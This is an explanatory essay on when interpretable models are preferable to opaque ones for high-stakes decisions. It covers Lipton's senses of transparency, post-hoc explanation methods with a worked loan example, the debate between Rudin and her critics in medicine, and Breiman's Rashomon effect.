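# When Interpretable Models Are Preferable to Opaque Ones, and How Explanation Needs Vary by Context

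## What interpretable models, opaque models and explanations are

A predictive model is a rule that takes known facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown. Banks use such models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and some American courts use them to predict whether the police will arrest a released prisoner again. Computers usually learn the rule from past cases. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card and apply by hand. Others contain millions of numbers, or belong to a company that keeps them secret. Researchers disagree about whether people should prefer readable models for important decisions, partly because they use "readable" and "explained" in several senses.

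A model's features are the facts it takes as input. In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a named feature, such as age or income, that means something on its own. In an image, a single pixel means almost nothing to a person. During training, a computer adjusts the model until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. A good fit proves little, because a flexible enough model can memorise those cases. The standard remedy, described in Grote and Buchholz's *Shaking up the dogma*, is to keep some cases out of training, use the finished model to predict their outcomes, and compare the predictions with the true outcomes. The model's score on these unseen cases is its held-out accuracy.

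A model can be right most of the time and still be useless. If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a model that predicts everyone will repay is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used a large American health survey to train a simple model to predict who would die within five years, and its AUC was 0.772. This means that the model gives a random person who died a higher risk than a random person who survived about 77% of the time. The AUC depends on who is in the sample. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a model for fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases.

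### Complexity, secrecy and what an explanation is about

According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), people may be unable to follow a model either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, is a trade secret, so outsiders cannot follow it even if its formula is short. Prior Labs has released TabPFN-3, its neural network for tabular data, for research, but people still cannot follow its millions of parameters. Both models are opaque. An interpretable model has a form constrained so that its intended users can follow how it turns inputs into an output.

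Readers can also mistake an explanation of a model for an explanation of the world. Chen and colleagues' mortality model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They applied two versions of the same explanation method to it. One gave body mass index no credit, which correctly describes the model. The other gave it some credit because body mass index is correlated with features the model used. Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different person. Someone whom a bank has refused wants to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to know about the biology and would willingly swap one model for another. Even for the biologist, the explanation only suggests what to investigate, because a correlation in the data may not be causal.

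### Three senses of transparency

"Transparent" has several meanings too, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three of them.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take in the whole model and work through every step from the inputs to the output in a reasonable time. It depends on both the size of the whole model and the number of steps needed for one prediction. For example, a decision tree that is twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million end points, so a clerk could trace one applicant through it in a few minutes without understanding the tree as a whole.

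*Decomposability* means that each input, number and calculation in a model has a meaning that a person can state, even if nobody can hold them all in mind at once. The meaning of a weight can depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

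*Algorithmic transparency* concerns how a model is trained. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a single best solution, even on unseen data, but nobody can prove this for modern deep networks. Later writers often stretch the term to cover any model whose steps from input to output can be inspected. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of the most similar stored cases.

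The common types of model differ widely on these tests. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A sparse decision tree is similar, but its conditions branch. A point scorecard adds up the points assigned to each feature, and doctors can memorise the smaller scorecards.

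A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves, one per feature, and adds up their heights. The effect of age might climb until 60 and then flatten, and a user can see this on a plot. With forty features there are forty plots, which a user can read one at a time but can't hold in mind together. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves, and a few pairwise interactions, by boosting. The computer fits a small tree, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this many times. Each tree in an EBM uses only one feature or one pair, so the trees that use only age add up to a single age curve. Ordinary boosted trees are fitted the same way but without this restriction, so age appears in hundreds of trees alongside other features, and no single curve shows its effect.

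A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to the results between layers. Even a small network is hard to describe. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' grades from three features.

Tabular foundation models are even harder to inspect. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on synthetic tables, with 53 million parameters for predicting categories and 58 million for predicting quantities. A user supplies rows with known outcomes together with the new rows, and the network produces the predictions in one pass. The model is not trained on the user's table, so a bank, for example, would have no fitted formula for its borrowers to print out. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) contrasts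 this with older methods and attributes the opacity to stacked layers that obscure the intermediate steps.

| Type of model | Can a person follow the whole? | Can a person follow the parts? | Do people understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list, sparse tree | Yes, if short | Yes | Yes; some methods prove that the result is the best possible |
| Point scorecard | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the developer set the points |
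| GAM | Only with few features | Yes, one curve per feature | Largely |
| EBM | Only with few features | Yes, curves and a few pairwise plots | The procedure, yes |
| Boosted trees | No | Single trees, but not their sum | The procedure, yes |
| Neural network | No | No | No |
| Tabular foundation model | No | No | No |

### Why the type of model does not settle the matter

The table describes typical cases. Lipton does not consider linear models, rule systems or trees inherently interpretable, since a very long rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin likewise describes a spectrum. At one end, a person understands how all the features work together. Near the other end, the model is only lightly constrained, for example so that its output must rise whenever one particular feature rises.

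Some models are partly interpretable and partly opaque. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a tabular foundation model whose rebuilt last layer makes every prediction a weighted average of the known outcomes in the user's table. A bank clerk could then see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but not why the network's earlier layers treated those borrowers as similar to the applicant.

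Small size is not enough to make a model interpretable either. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree that sorts images of digits using the grey values of single pixels. The tree is three questions deep, with at most seven questions in all, so it is easy to apply, but the post's author could not see why it splits on those pixels. A tree of the same size built on features that people can describe, such as the number of corners, made more sense but was less accurate. The same problem arises with tabular data when somebody has anonymised the columns or blended them into composite scores. Readers cannot tell what even a short scorecard means if it awards 12 points for "component 7 above 0.3".

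Whether the pixel tree is simulatable depends on which definition is used. It passes Lipton's test, because a person can carry out its steps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, counts a model as simulatable only if it is also decomposable, which requires inputs that a person can readily interpret. The stricter definition seems more useful here, because someone who follows a rule without knowing what it refers to cannot spot a mistake in it.

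### How explanations of opaque models work

To explain an opaque model, people usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes, and people disagree about whether fidelity can ever be high enough for important decisions. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, while a local one describes a single output. These can differ because a feature that decides one output may hardly matter overall.

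Many local explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, a well-known method of this kind. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The paper applies LIME to a classifier that sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

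SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's share as the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value is filled in, taken over every possible order of filling in the features one at a time. The calculation starts from the model's average output, so the shares add up exactly to the difference between that average and the output for the case being explained. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value.

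Using an "average" involves a choice, however. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every such method needs a reference point, and a different reference point gives different shares.

Saliency maps do a similar job for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score for a given label, which takes one backward pass through the network. They then draw a map in which the pixels that affect the score more are brighter. The map shows where those pixels are, but not how the network uses them.

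A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Wachter and colleagues find one by searching for an input x′ that makes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) small, where f is the model, x the actual case, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. The result depends heavily on d. With a naive distance, the counterfactual for one law student changed a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. After they scaled each feature by how much it normally varies, the counterfactual kept the student's grade average the same and changed the entrance exam score instead.

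### One applicant, two models

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with the following card and approves anyone who reaches 60 points.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Annual income | under £20,000: 0; £20,000 to £34,999: 15; £35,000 or more: 30 |
| Years in current job | under 2: 0; 2 to 5: 10; more than 5: 20 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | none: 40; one: 20; two or more: 0 |

An applicant earns £28,000, has been in the same job for three years and has missed one payment. That makes 15 + 10 + 20 = 45 points, and the lender refuses. The applicant can use the card to redo the sum and test any change. If the missed payment is a clerical error, correcting it brings the total to 65 and reverses the decision. A rise in income to £35,000 brings it to exactly 60. Staying longer in the job adds only 10 points, which is too few. The card doesn't show why a missed payment lowers the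 score by 20 points, or whether a higher income would make this person more likely to repay.

Now the lender switches to several hundred boosted trees, which estimate the probability of default from the same three features. The lender approves applicants whose estimate is 20% or below. Our applicant's estimate is 28%, so the lender rejects the application again, this time with no card to consult.

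The lender therefore computes a SHAP-style attribution. To keep the calculation short, it uses one typical borrower as the reference instead of averaging over many. This borrower earns £36,000, has been in the job for six years and has missed no payments. The lender then runs the model on every combination of the applicant's and this borrower's values.

| Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Estimated risk of default |
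|---|---|---|---|
| £36,000 | 6 | 0 | 10% |
| £36,000 | 3 | 0 | 12% |
| £28,000 | 6 | 0 | 17% |
| £36,000 | 6 | 1 | 20% |
| £28,000 | 3 | 0 | 21% |
| £36,000 | 3 | 1 | 22% |
| £28,000 | 6 | 1 | 27% |
| £28,000 | 3 | 1 | 28% |

Three features can enter in six orders. The missed payment adds 10 percentage points in the four orders where it comes first or second (from 10% to 20%, for instance) and 7 in the two where it comes last (from 21% to 28%), so its share is the average, 9 points. The same calculation gives 7 points for income and 2 for the job. The starting 10% plus the three shares equals 28%.

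The applicant receives the three shares and learns that the missed payment counted most. Without the missed payment, the model's estimate for the same person would be 21%, and the lender would still refuse. The applicant can't work this out from the shares, because subtracting the missed payment's 9 from 28 gives 19, which would be under the limit. The two results differ because the share is an average over orders, several of which involve a better-paid or longer-serving person than the applicant. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the general point that a list of attributions does not by itself let anyone predict an output.

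A counterfactual tells the applicant what change would have led to approval, which the applicant was trying to work out by subtraction. The lender's search returns the statement "Had your income been £40,000, we would have approved the loan." This gives the applicant a definite target as long as the model and the other two features stay the same. It leaves out that £30,000 with a clean payment record would also have sufficed, at 19%, and it gives someone with a wrongly recorded missed payment no reason to check the record. Wachter and colleagues suggest supplying several different counterfactuals for this reason. Even a long list would describe only the lender's model, since the method doesn't require knowledge of what causes people to default.

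## Arguments for one general rule about which model to use

The lender in the last example switched from a card that applicants could check to a model that they could not. Researchers have proposed two general rules for choices like this. Rudin argues that anyone making high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model. Several philosophers of medicine argue instead that an opaque model is acceptable once thorough testing has shown it to be reliable.

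### The case for interpretable models

Rudin begins with two technical premises. The first is that on tabular data with meaningful features, a carefully built interpretable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one. The second is that no post-hoc explanation can match an opaque model on every input, because one that did would make the original model unnecessary. If both premises hold, someone who picks an opaque model gains little accuracy and can't fully understand the model through explanations added later. Her other premises concern what happens when people use a model in practice.

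Decision-makers often have information that the model leaves out. COMPAS, for instance, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh that alongside the score themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. If they could read the formula, they would see that it omits the seriousness of the crime.

A published list of inputs would have shown judges what COMPAS omits, but not how far to adjust the score. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that the philosopher Krishnan takes a more optimistic view, though, holding that people can combine their own judgement with a model's output as long as they know which features it considered. A readable model helps a little more than a list because it supplies a scale. On the lender's card, a missed payment takes off 20 points, so a clerk who learns that an applicant went bankrupt last year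 can compare the bankruptcy with a missed payment, but still has to guess how many points to deduct.

Input errors are another practical problem. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and people type them in. If each entry had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all 130 were right would be 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. With three inputs, about 3% would. According to Rudin, typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail, so two people with identical histories can receive different decisions by accident.

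The 1% error rate is an assumption, and the 73% figure also assumes that errors are independent. If a few careless clerks make most of the errors, the errors will be concentrated on fewer forms. Many errors also will not change the final score, whereas in a very short model one error can decide the outcome. The three-rule list described earlier predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, so typing 4 instead of 3 reverses the prediction for a 30-year-old. But the defendant can find the error, because there are only three facts to check, and anyone can redo the prediction with the correct ones. This argument supports models with few inputs as much as readable ones, since an interpretable model with 130 inputs would have just as many typing errors.

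The list is Rudin's main evidence that courts could do without COMPAS. A program called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida, by searching for the rule list that minimises the share of past cases misclassified plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them without checking each one. It found the best list in under a minute. On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS flagged similar shares of the people the police later arrested, and similar shares of those they did not. The list is free, whereas COMPAS requires an expensive licence.

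The comparison between COMPAS and three rules is good evidence against paying for a secret tool, at least in one Florida county, but weaker evidence against complex models. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company published it. So the comparison does not show whether three rules could also replace a large neural network.

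Rudin's evidence on repairing data comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The team had free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and results from a new programme of manhole inspections, which were hard to combine. When the researchers ran different algorithms on one fixed version of the data, performance differed by at most 1%. They gained much more by reading a model, noticing something wrong, correcting the data and training again, and in doing so they discovered that some of their assumptions about the data were false. The most accurate final models were sparse and used meaningful features. She concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy, and that benchmarks on a fixed dataset miss this gain because they leave out the stage at which understanding helps most.

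The case is instructive, but it is only one project, and no second team tried to repair the same data with an opaque model and post-hoc explanations. People do sometimes find such faults without an interpretable model. Rudin cites researchers who noticed that their neural network for chest x-rays was picking up the word "portable", which identified the type of x-ray machine. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, describe how Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a secret health insurance algorithm, used on millions of Americans every year, was biased against Black patients. Obermeyer's team worked from outside, with large, detailed datasets and a good deal of ingenuity, and Yoon and colleagues think the work would have been appreciably easier if the team could have seen how the algorithm reached its results. It seems that interpretability makes faults easier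 to find, and that this matters most when nobody has the money or determination to investigate from outside.

### Objections to the first rule

Some people defend secrecy because they think applicants will game any model they can read. Rudin answers that a model people can game was probably badly designed. If applicants can raise a credit score only by becoming more creditworthy, publishing the formula does good. This argument is convincing for a feature such as paying bills on time, but less so for features that only correlate with the outcome. For example, the lender's card awards points for years in the current job, and an applicant could put off changing jobs to collect them without becoming any more likely to repay.

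Interpretable models also take more work. Finding the best short rule list or scorecard is computationally hard, and someone who knows the field has to decide which features make sense. Rudin accepts that an opaque method is much easier when the data are clean and complete, and that many organisations employ nobody who can build a good interpretable model. She replies that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for a court system that will score many thousands of defendants, but a single clinic might reasonably disagree.

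Rudin considers the commercial obstacle the hardest. A company can sell licences for a secret score, but it can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. The company also escapes most of the harm when its model is wrong, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistyped answer. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air quality ratings from BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why, because the model was secret. Rudin thinks only policy can resolve this conflict of interest, and proposes legal requirements that would push companies to try interpretable models first.

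She allows that some high-stakes application might need a fully opaque model, but reports that she has not yet encountered such a case in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

### The case for tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London defended the rival rule in 2019 by comparing opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out this argument before criticising it, and adds similar examples from other writers, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

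Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, so a plausible explanation of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does. For a long time surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Trials can also show that a treatment works when nobody knows why. Careful testing is therefore a better reason to trust a treatment than an explanation is, and the same should apply to a diagnostic model.

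The last step is that preferring explanations can harm patients. If an opaque model detects 92% of cancers and an interpretable one 90%, choosing the interpretable model means 20 more missed cases among 1,000 patients with cancer. London concludes, in a line that Hatherley and colleagues quote, that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He would accept the preference if there were concrete assurance that patients gain something else that makes up for the risk. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers a less accurate model, who must show what patients get in return, whereas Rudin puts it on the seller of an opaque model, who must show that no interpretable model does as well.

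In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) pair the second rule with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff are justified in believing that a program has calculated the right chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable, even if none of them can follow the calculation. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) contrasts this kind of justification, which comes from outside the algorithm, with justification by transparency, which relies on showing how the algorithm's variables and functions produce its outputs.

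A good test score does not by itself make a process reliable in this sense. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence, which Durán and Formanek had first proposed for computer simulations:

- verification and validation, in which developers compare the outputs with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model
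- the record of successes and failures in earlier uses
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Buijsman illustrates why the list matters with a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a technical accuracy test, but it would be unreliable because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against transparency directly. If a second program explains an opaque algorithm by displaying its inner workings as a heatmap or a decision tree, the user has to trust that program too, and it may be just as opaque and may leave out relevant variables. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations, and Rudin could accept all of it. It does not apply to interpretable models, because people can read a three-rule list without a second program. Durán and Jongsma's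 only objection to interpretable models is that insisting on them may defeat the purpose of using AI, which assumes the loss of accuracy that Rudin disputes.

Their version of the second rule is milder than it first appears, because they separate believing an output from acting on it. Imagine an algorithm that reliably detects when a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the output and want to put safety first. The algorithm's reliability justifies believing its output, but doctors and patients must still decide what to do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear in the gap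 between justifying a belief and justifying an action.

### Why a reliable model may not lead to good decisions

The comparison with medicines has a weak point, because some models now do part of a doctor's job, which a drug such as aspirin does not. Yoon and colleagues mention a smartphone app that screens for diabetic eye disease in places with few eye doctors. Whether people can follow such a model's reasoning affects who is responsible when its mistakes cause harm. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that mistakes COVID-19 for a common cold, so that the doctor sends home a patient who needed help with breathing. A doctor who could follow the faulty reasoning and went ahead anyway carries more of the blame than one who had no means of seeing the fault.

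Courts already struggle to judge decisions based on software recommendations. Yoon and colleagues describe a 2018 legal case about a young woman who asked her doctor for help losing weight. The doctor prescribed two medicines that a software tool recommended, although they were medically unsuitable for her, and she died. The court at first ruled in favour of the doctor and the software company because it thought the medical expert who criticised the prescription did not know enough about programming. An appeal later succeeded. With an opaque model, even a programmer might have been unable to tell the court why the tool recommended those medicines.

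Hatherley and colleagues argue that patients benefit from a model only if clinicians use it, and that clinicians may refuse to use what they can't follow. Research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, finds that it is most common among users who are experts in the field, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. Clinicians don't always put accuracy first, either. In one interview study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, a pathologist was content for a model just to point out suspicious regions of an image, and said it didn't have to be very accurate because the pathologist would look at those regions anyway.

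Even if this preference is only a prejudice, they argue, a designer has reason to respect it, since an accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore it. This is sound advice for designers today, but it is weaker as a general rule because habits change. Yoon and colleagues observe that doctors accept medicines with unknown mechanisms because the profession has a standard, familiar process for testing and introducing drugs. Doctors might also accept opaque models once there is a comparable process for them.

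The reply's more lasting point is that accuracy and benefit to patients are different things. Hatherley and colleagues point out that, when they wrote, there was a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical models had improved patients' health. Buijsman gathers experiments that show how the benefit of an accurate model can disappear. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time, and those advised by an 86% accurate model were right 53.9% of the time, because people who disagreed with the model kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate model did worse, and spent less time on the task, than those with a 75% accurate one.

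These results count against judging a model by its accuracy alone, but they do not show that an interpretable model would have done better, since nobody in either comparison received one. Buijsman admits that the usual post-hoc explanations have hardly improved people's decisions in experiments. He suggests this is because they gave people no real understanding of the model, and he cites a few studies in which explanations tailored to the task did reduce overreliance. Given this evidence, it is reasonable to hope that better explanations would improve decisions, but he has not established that they would.

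### Outcomes and procedures

Buijsman's larger contribution is to separate two kinds of reason for wanting explanations. Outcome-based reasons rest on the claim that explanations lead to better decisions. Explanations may help people rely on a model appropriately, and they help correct mistakes afterwards. Someone who disputes the reasoning behind a refusal, and not just the facts on file, has to know what the reasoning was. Engineers can also repair a fault more easily if they understand it. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess the cause from the shape and colour, but most faults are less obvious. Because these reasons depend on results, Buijsman grants that they give no ground for rejecting an opaque system that still produces better decisions once these difficulties are taken into account.

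Procedural reasons apply even when the results are the same. If two benefits offices refuse the same people but only one can tell them why, those refused by the other can't argue back or plan so that their next application succeeds. Buijsman reviews several accounts of what is wrong with this. Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to speak up for their own interests on an informed basis. Vaassen appeals to people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals, and Lazar to the principle that those who exercise power over others in a democracy owe them reasons.

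Defenders of opaque models can reply that an office could instead publish general information about the model's purpose, how often it errs and in which groups, and how well the appeals process works. The public could then object to the system as a whole. Buijsman has proposed such measures himself but thinks they fall short for individuals. A claimant may have no objection to the system and still believe it got their claim wrong.

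### The charge of a double standard

Supporters of opaque models often complain that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Doctors accept colleagues' opinions without being able to inspect their brains. Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, note that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. If a human expert with a good record and a doubtful explanation is acceptable, an opaque model with a better record should be too.

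Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a powerful argument against banning opaque models outright, but add that it doesn't settle which model to use. The fact that surgeons are also opaque doesn't help a hospital choose between an opaque model and an interpretable one.

Buijsman offers a different answer, which is that human explanations serve to let other people evaluate a decision. When a doctor gives reasons for a diagnosis, colleagues can judge those reasons and decide whether to agree, even if the doctor's account of how the idea first arose is inaccurate. Hatherley and colleagues, writing in another context, distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows that the judgement is a good one. People are poor at explaining their judgements in this sense but often quite good at justifying them. Human decision-makers therefore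 already meet a standard that a bare risk score does not, and it is consistent to ask a machine to meet it too.

Buijsman infers that giving reasons probably improves decisions, because people bother to do it when the stakes are high. But people might also give reasons to protect themselves or to win arguments. And a doctor who agrees with an opaque model can often justify the decision from the patient's symptoms and test results. The charge of a double standard is weakest when nobody can supply such a justification, as when the score is the only reason for a refusal.

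### Views that reject a single rule

Buijsman argues that people may use an opaque model in high-stakes work as long as its role allows someone to explain the final decision without referring to the model. He describes a sepsis system that suggests which tests to run but makes no diagnosis, so doctors can explain their diagnosis entirely by the test results. He also describes a health insurer whose model pays out high-scoring claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing any advice from the model. Only employees reject claims, and they can give reasons for doing so.

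A third example, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, fits less neatly. One radiologist and one AI system read each x-ray separately, and the clinic called a woman back for more tests if either raised a concern. Screening found more cancers and took less of the radiologists' time. But when only the AI system raises a concern, the clinic can tell the woman that the system flagged her but not why. Buijsman acknowledges that a recall is itself a high-stakes decision, since false alarms have serious downsides, but relies on the fact that people make the final diagnosis. Whether an opaque model is far enough from "the decision" therefore depends on whether that means the recall or the final diagnosis.

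Grote and Buchholz deny that one rule could cover the choice of model. They say a trade-off exists when we cannot have two desirable things together and the choice between them is hard because each option is better in some respects. In many applications, they argue, at least one of these conditions is not met. Predicting reoffending from age and prior offences does not meet the first, because a short rule list is both readable and as accurate as COMPAS. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, does not meet the second. Researchers treat its predictions as hypotheses to test in the laboratory, and nobody is yet close to understanding how proteins fold, so for the time being accuracy clearly matters more. Once people have specified the field and the purpose, they can often settle the choice on epistemic grounds, that is, by asking only what will best help them reach true beliefs.

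This contradicts a view common among philosophers of science. They start from what they call inductive risk. Any test can err in two directions, and how much evidence to demand depends on how bad each error would be. Deciding when to call a mammogram suspicious requires weighing missed cancers against needless biopsies, and no amount of data can determine how to do that. Biddle, whom Grote and Buchholz take as the main representative of this view, argues that balancing accuracy against interpretability requires the same kind of value judgement, as do many other choices in building a model.

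Grote and Buchholz seem right about their clearest cases. If two models are equally accurate and only one is readable, choosing between them takes no moral philosophy. Their argument is less convincing when the readable model is slightly less accurate. They discuss a network for mammograms that compares parts of each image with typical examples and whose accuracy "comes close to the state of the art". Whether close is good enough depends on how many more cancers it would miss and what radiologists gain from being able to follow the model's reasoning, which is the sort of weighing Biddle has in mind. Specifying the purpose can also involve values. A court that asks for the most accurate prediction of arrest has already decided that arrest is the right thing to predict. Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no epistemic solution, and present their method partly as a way to identify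 them. They also leave out foundation models, because it is unclear how to establish the accuracy of a model trained on much of the internet.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think that both general rules overlook what a medical professional needs to know. Post-hoc explanations of each output and accuracy scores both have limitations. They propose an institutional explanation, which gives the reasons a professional should rely on a particular system in a particular setting. A nurse with a new sepsis alarm, for example, might want to know which hospitals the training data came from, what counts as a correct alarm, and who checks whether the system is getting worse. The institutions that design and deploy the system have to disclose their assumptions, consult experts and users about how it will work in practice, and set up audits.

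Much of an institutional explanation overlaps with the evidence that Durán and Jongsma require for reliability, but someone must also pass it on to the people at the bedside. Interpretable models need this explanation too, because a nurse can add up a scorecard correctly without knowing whether anyone has tested it on similar patients. But an institutional explanation is addressed to the professional, so it gives the nurse grounds for trusting the alarm in general and doesn't give the patient the reason it went off.

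### Disagreements of fact and disagreements of value

London and Rudin are closer than their conclusions suggest. London objects to giving up accuracy, so his objection doesn't apply where an interpretable model is just as accurate. Rudin's premises are mostly about preventing errors, so her case would be much weaker where an opaque model clearly led to fewer errors in actual use. They disagree largely about factual questions: how big the accuracy gap is and on what kind of data, whether people catch more mistakes with a readable model, and whether clinicians will use an opaque one and rely on it appropriately. Researchers can measure these things, and the answers may differ between a court's table of prior offences and x-rays.

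Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the measurements. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people entitled to a benefit, an opaque model wrongly refuses 40 and an interpretable model wrongly refuses 50, and that only people who know the reason for a refusal can appeal successfully. If 15 of the 50 do so, the interpretable model leaves 35 people wrongly refused and is better on outcomes alone. If only 5 do, it leaves 45. Five more people then go without money they are owed than under the opaque model, but everyone can learn the reason for a refusal and dispute it. In that case, someone who cares only about outcomes will choose the opaque model, while someone who accepts the procedural reasons might not.

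The burden of proof is also partly a question of value. A hospital or court often has to choose a model before anyone has compared a good interpretable model with an opaque one for the task. Rudin's default risks losing some accuracy for no good reason, while London's risks keeping a flawed model that nobody can inspect. Which default is better depends on how likely each mistake is, how bad it would be, and whom it would harm.

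## Why a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one

Before choosing which model to build, a deployer can use theory to partly predict whether an interpretable model will be less accurate than an opaque one. The answer depends on how noisy the problem is, how much data there is, and how closely simple models can approximate complex ones.

### Breiman's two claims

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, claimed that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear formula that uses five of 30 features. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas generally have errors within 1% of the lowest. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error on unseen cases. He also trained a small neural network 100 times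 from random starting points and reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. He named this abundance of similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same events.

Breiman also claimed that accuracy generally requires complexity. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, each trained with some randomness. These are some of his error rates on unseen cases:

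| Dataset | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass types | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten postcode digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict between interpretability and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

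In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman's claim that many different models can be about equally good generally can't hold for the same problem as his claim that simpler models are less accurate. If many different models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple. She also thinks Breiman tested the wrong simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that builds a tree by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall. His other simple model was linear regression, in which a score must rise or fall steadily with age. A generalized additive model (GAM) can fit more complicated patterns, such as the risk of reoffending, which falls with age and then levels off.

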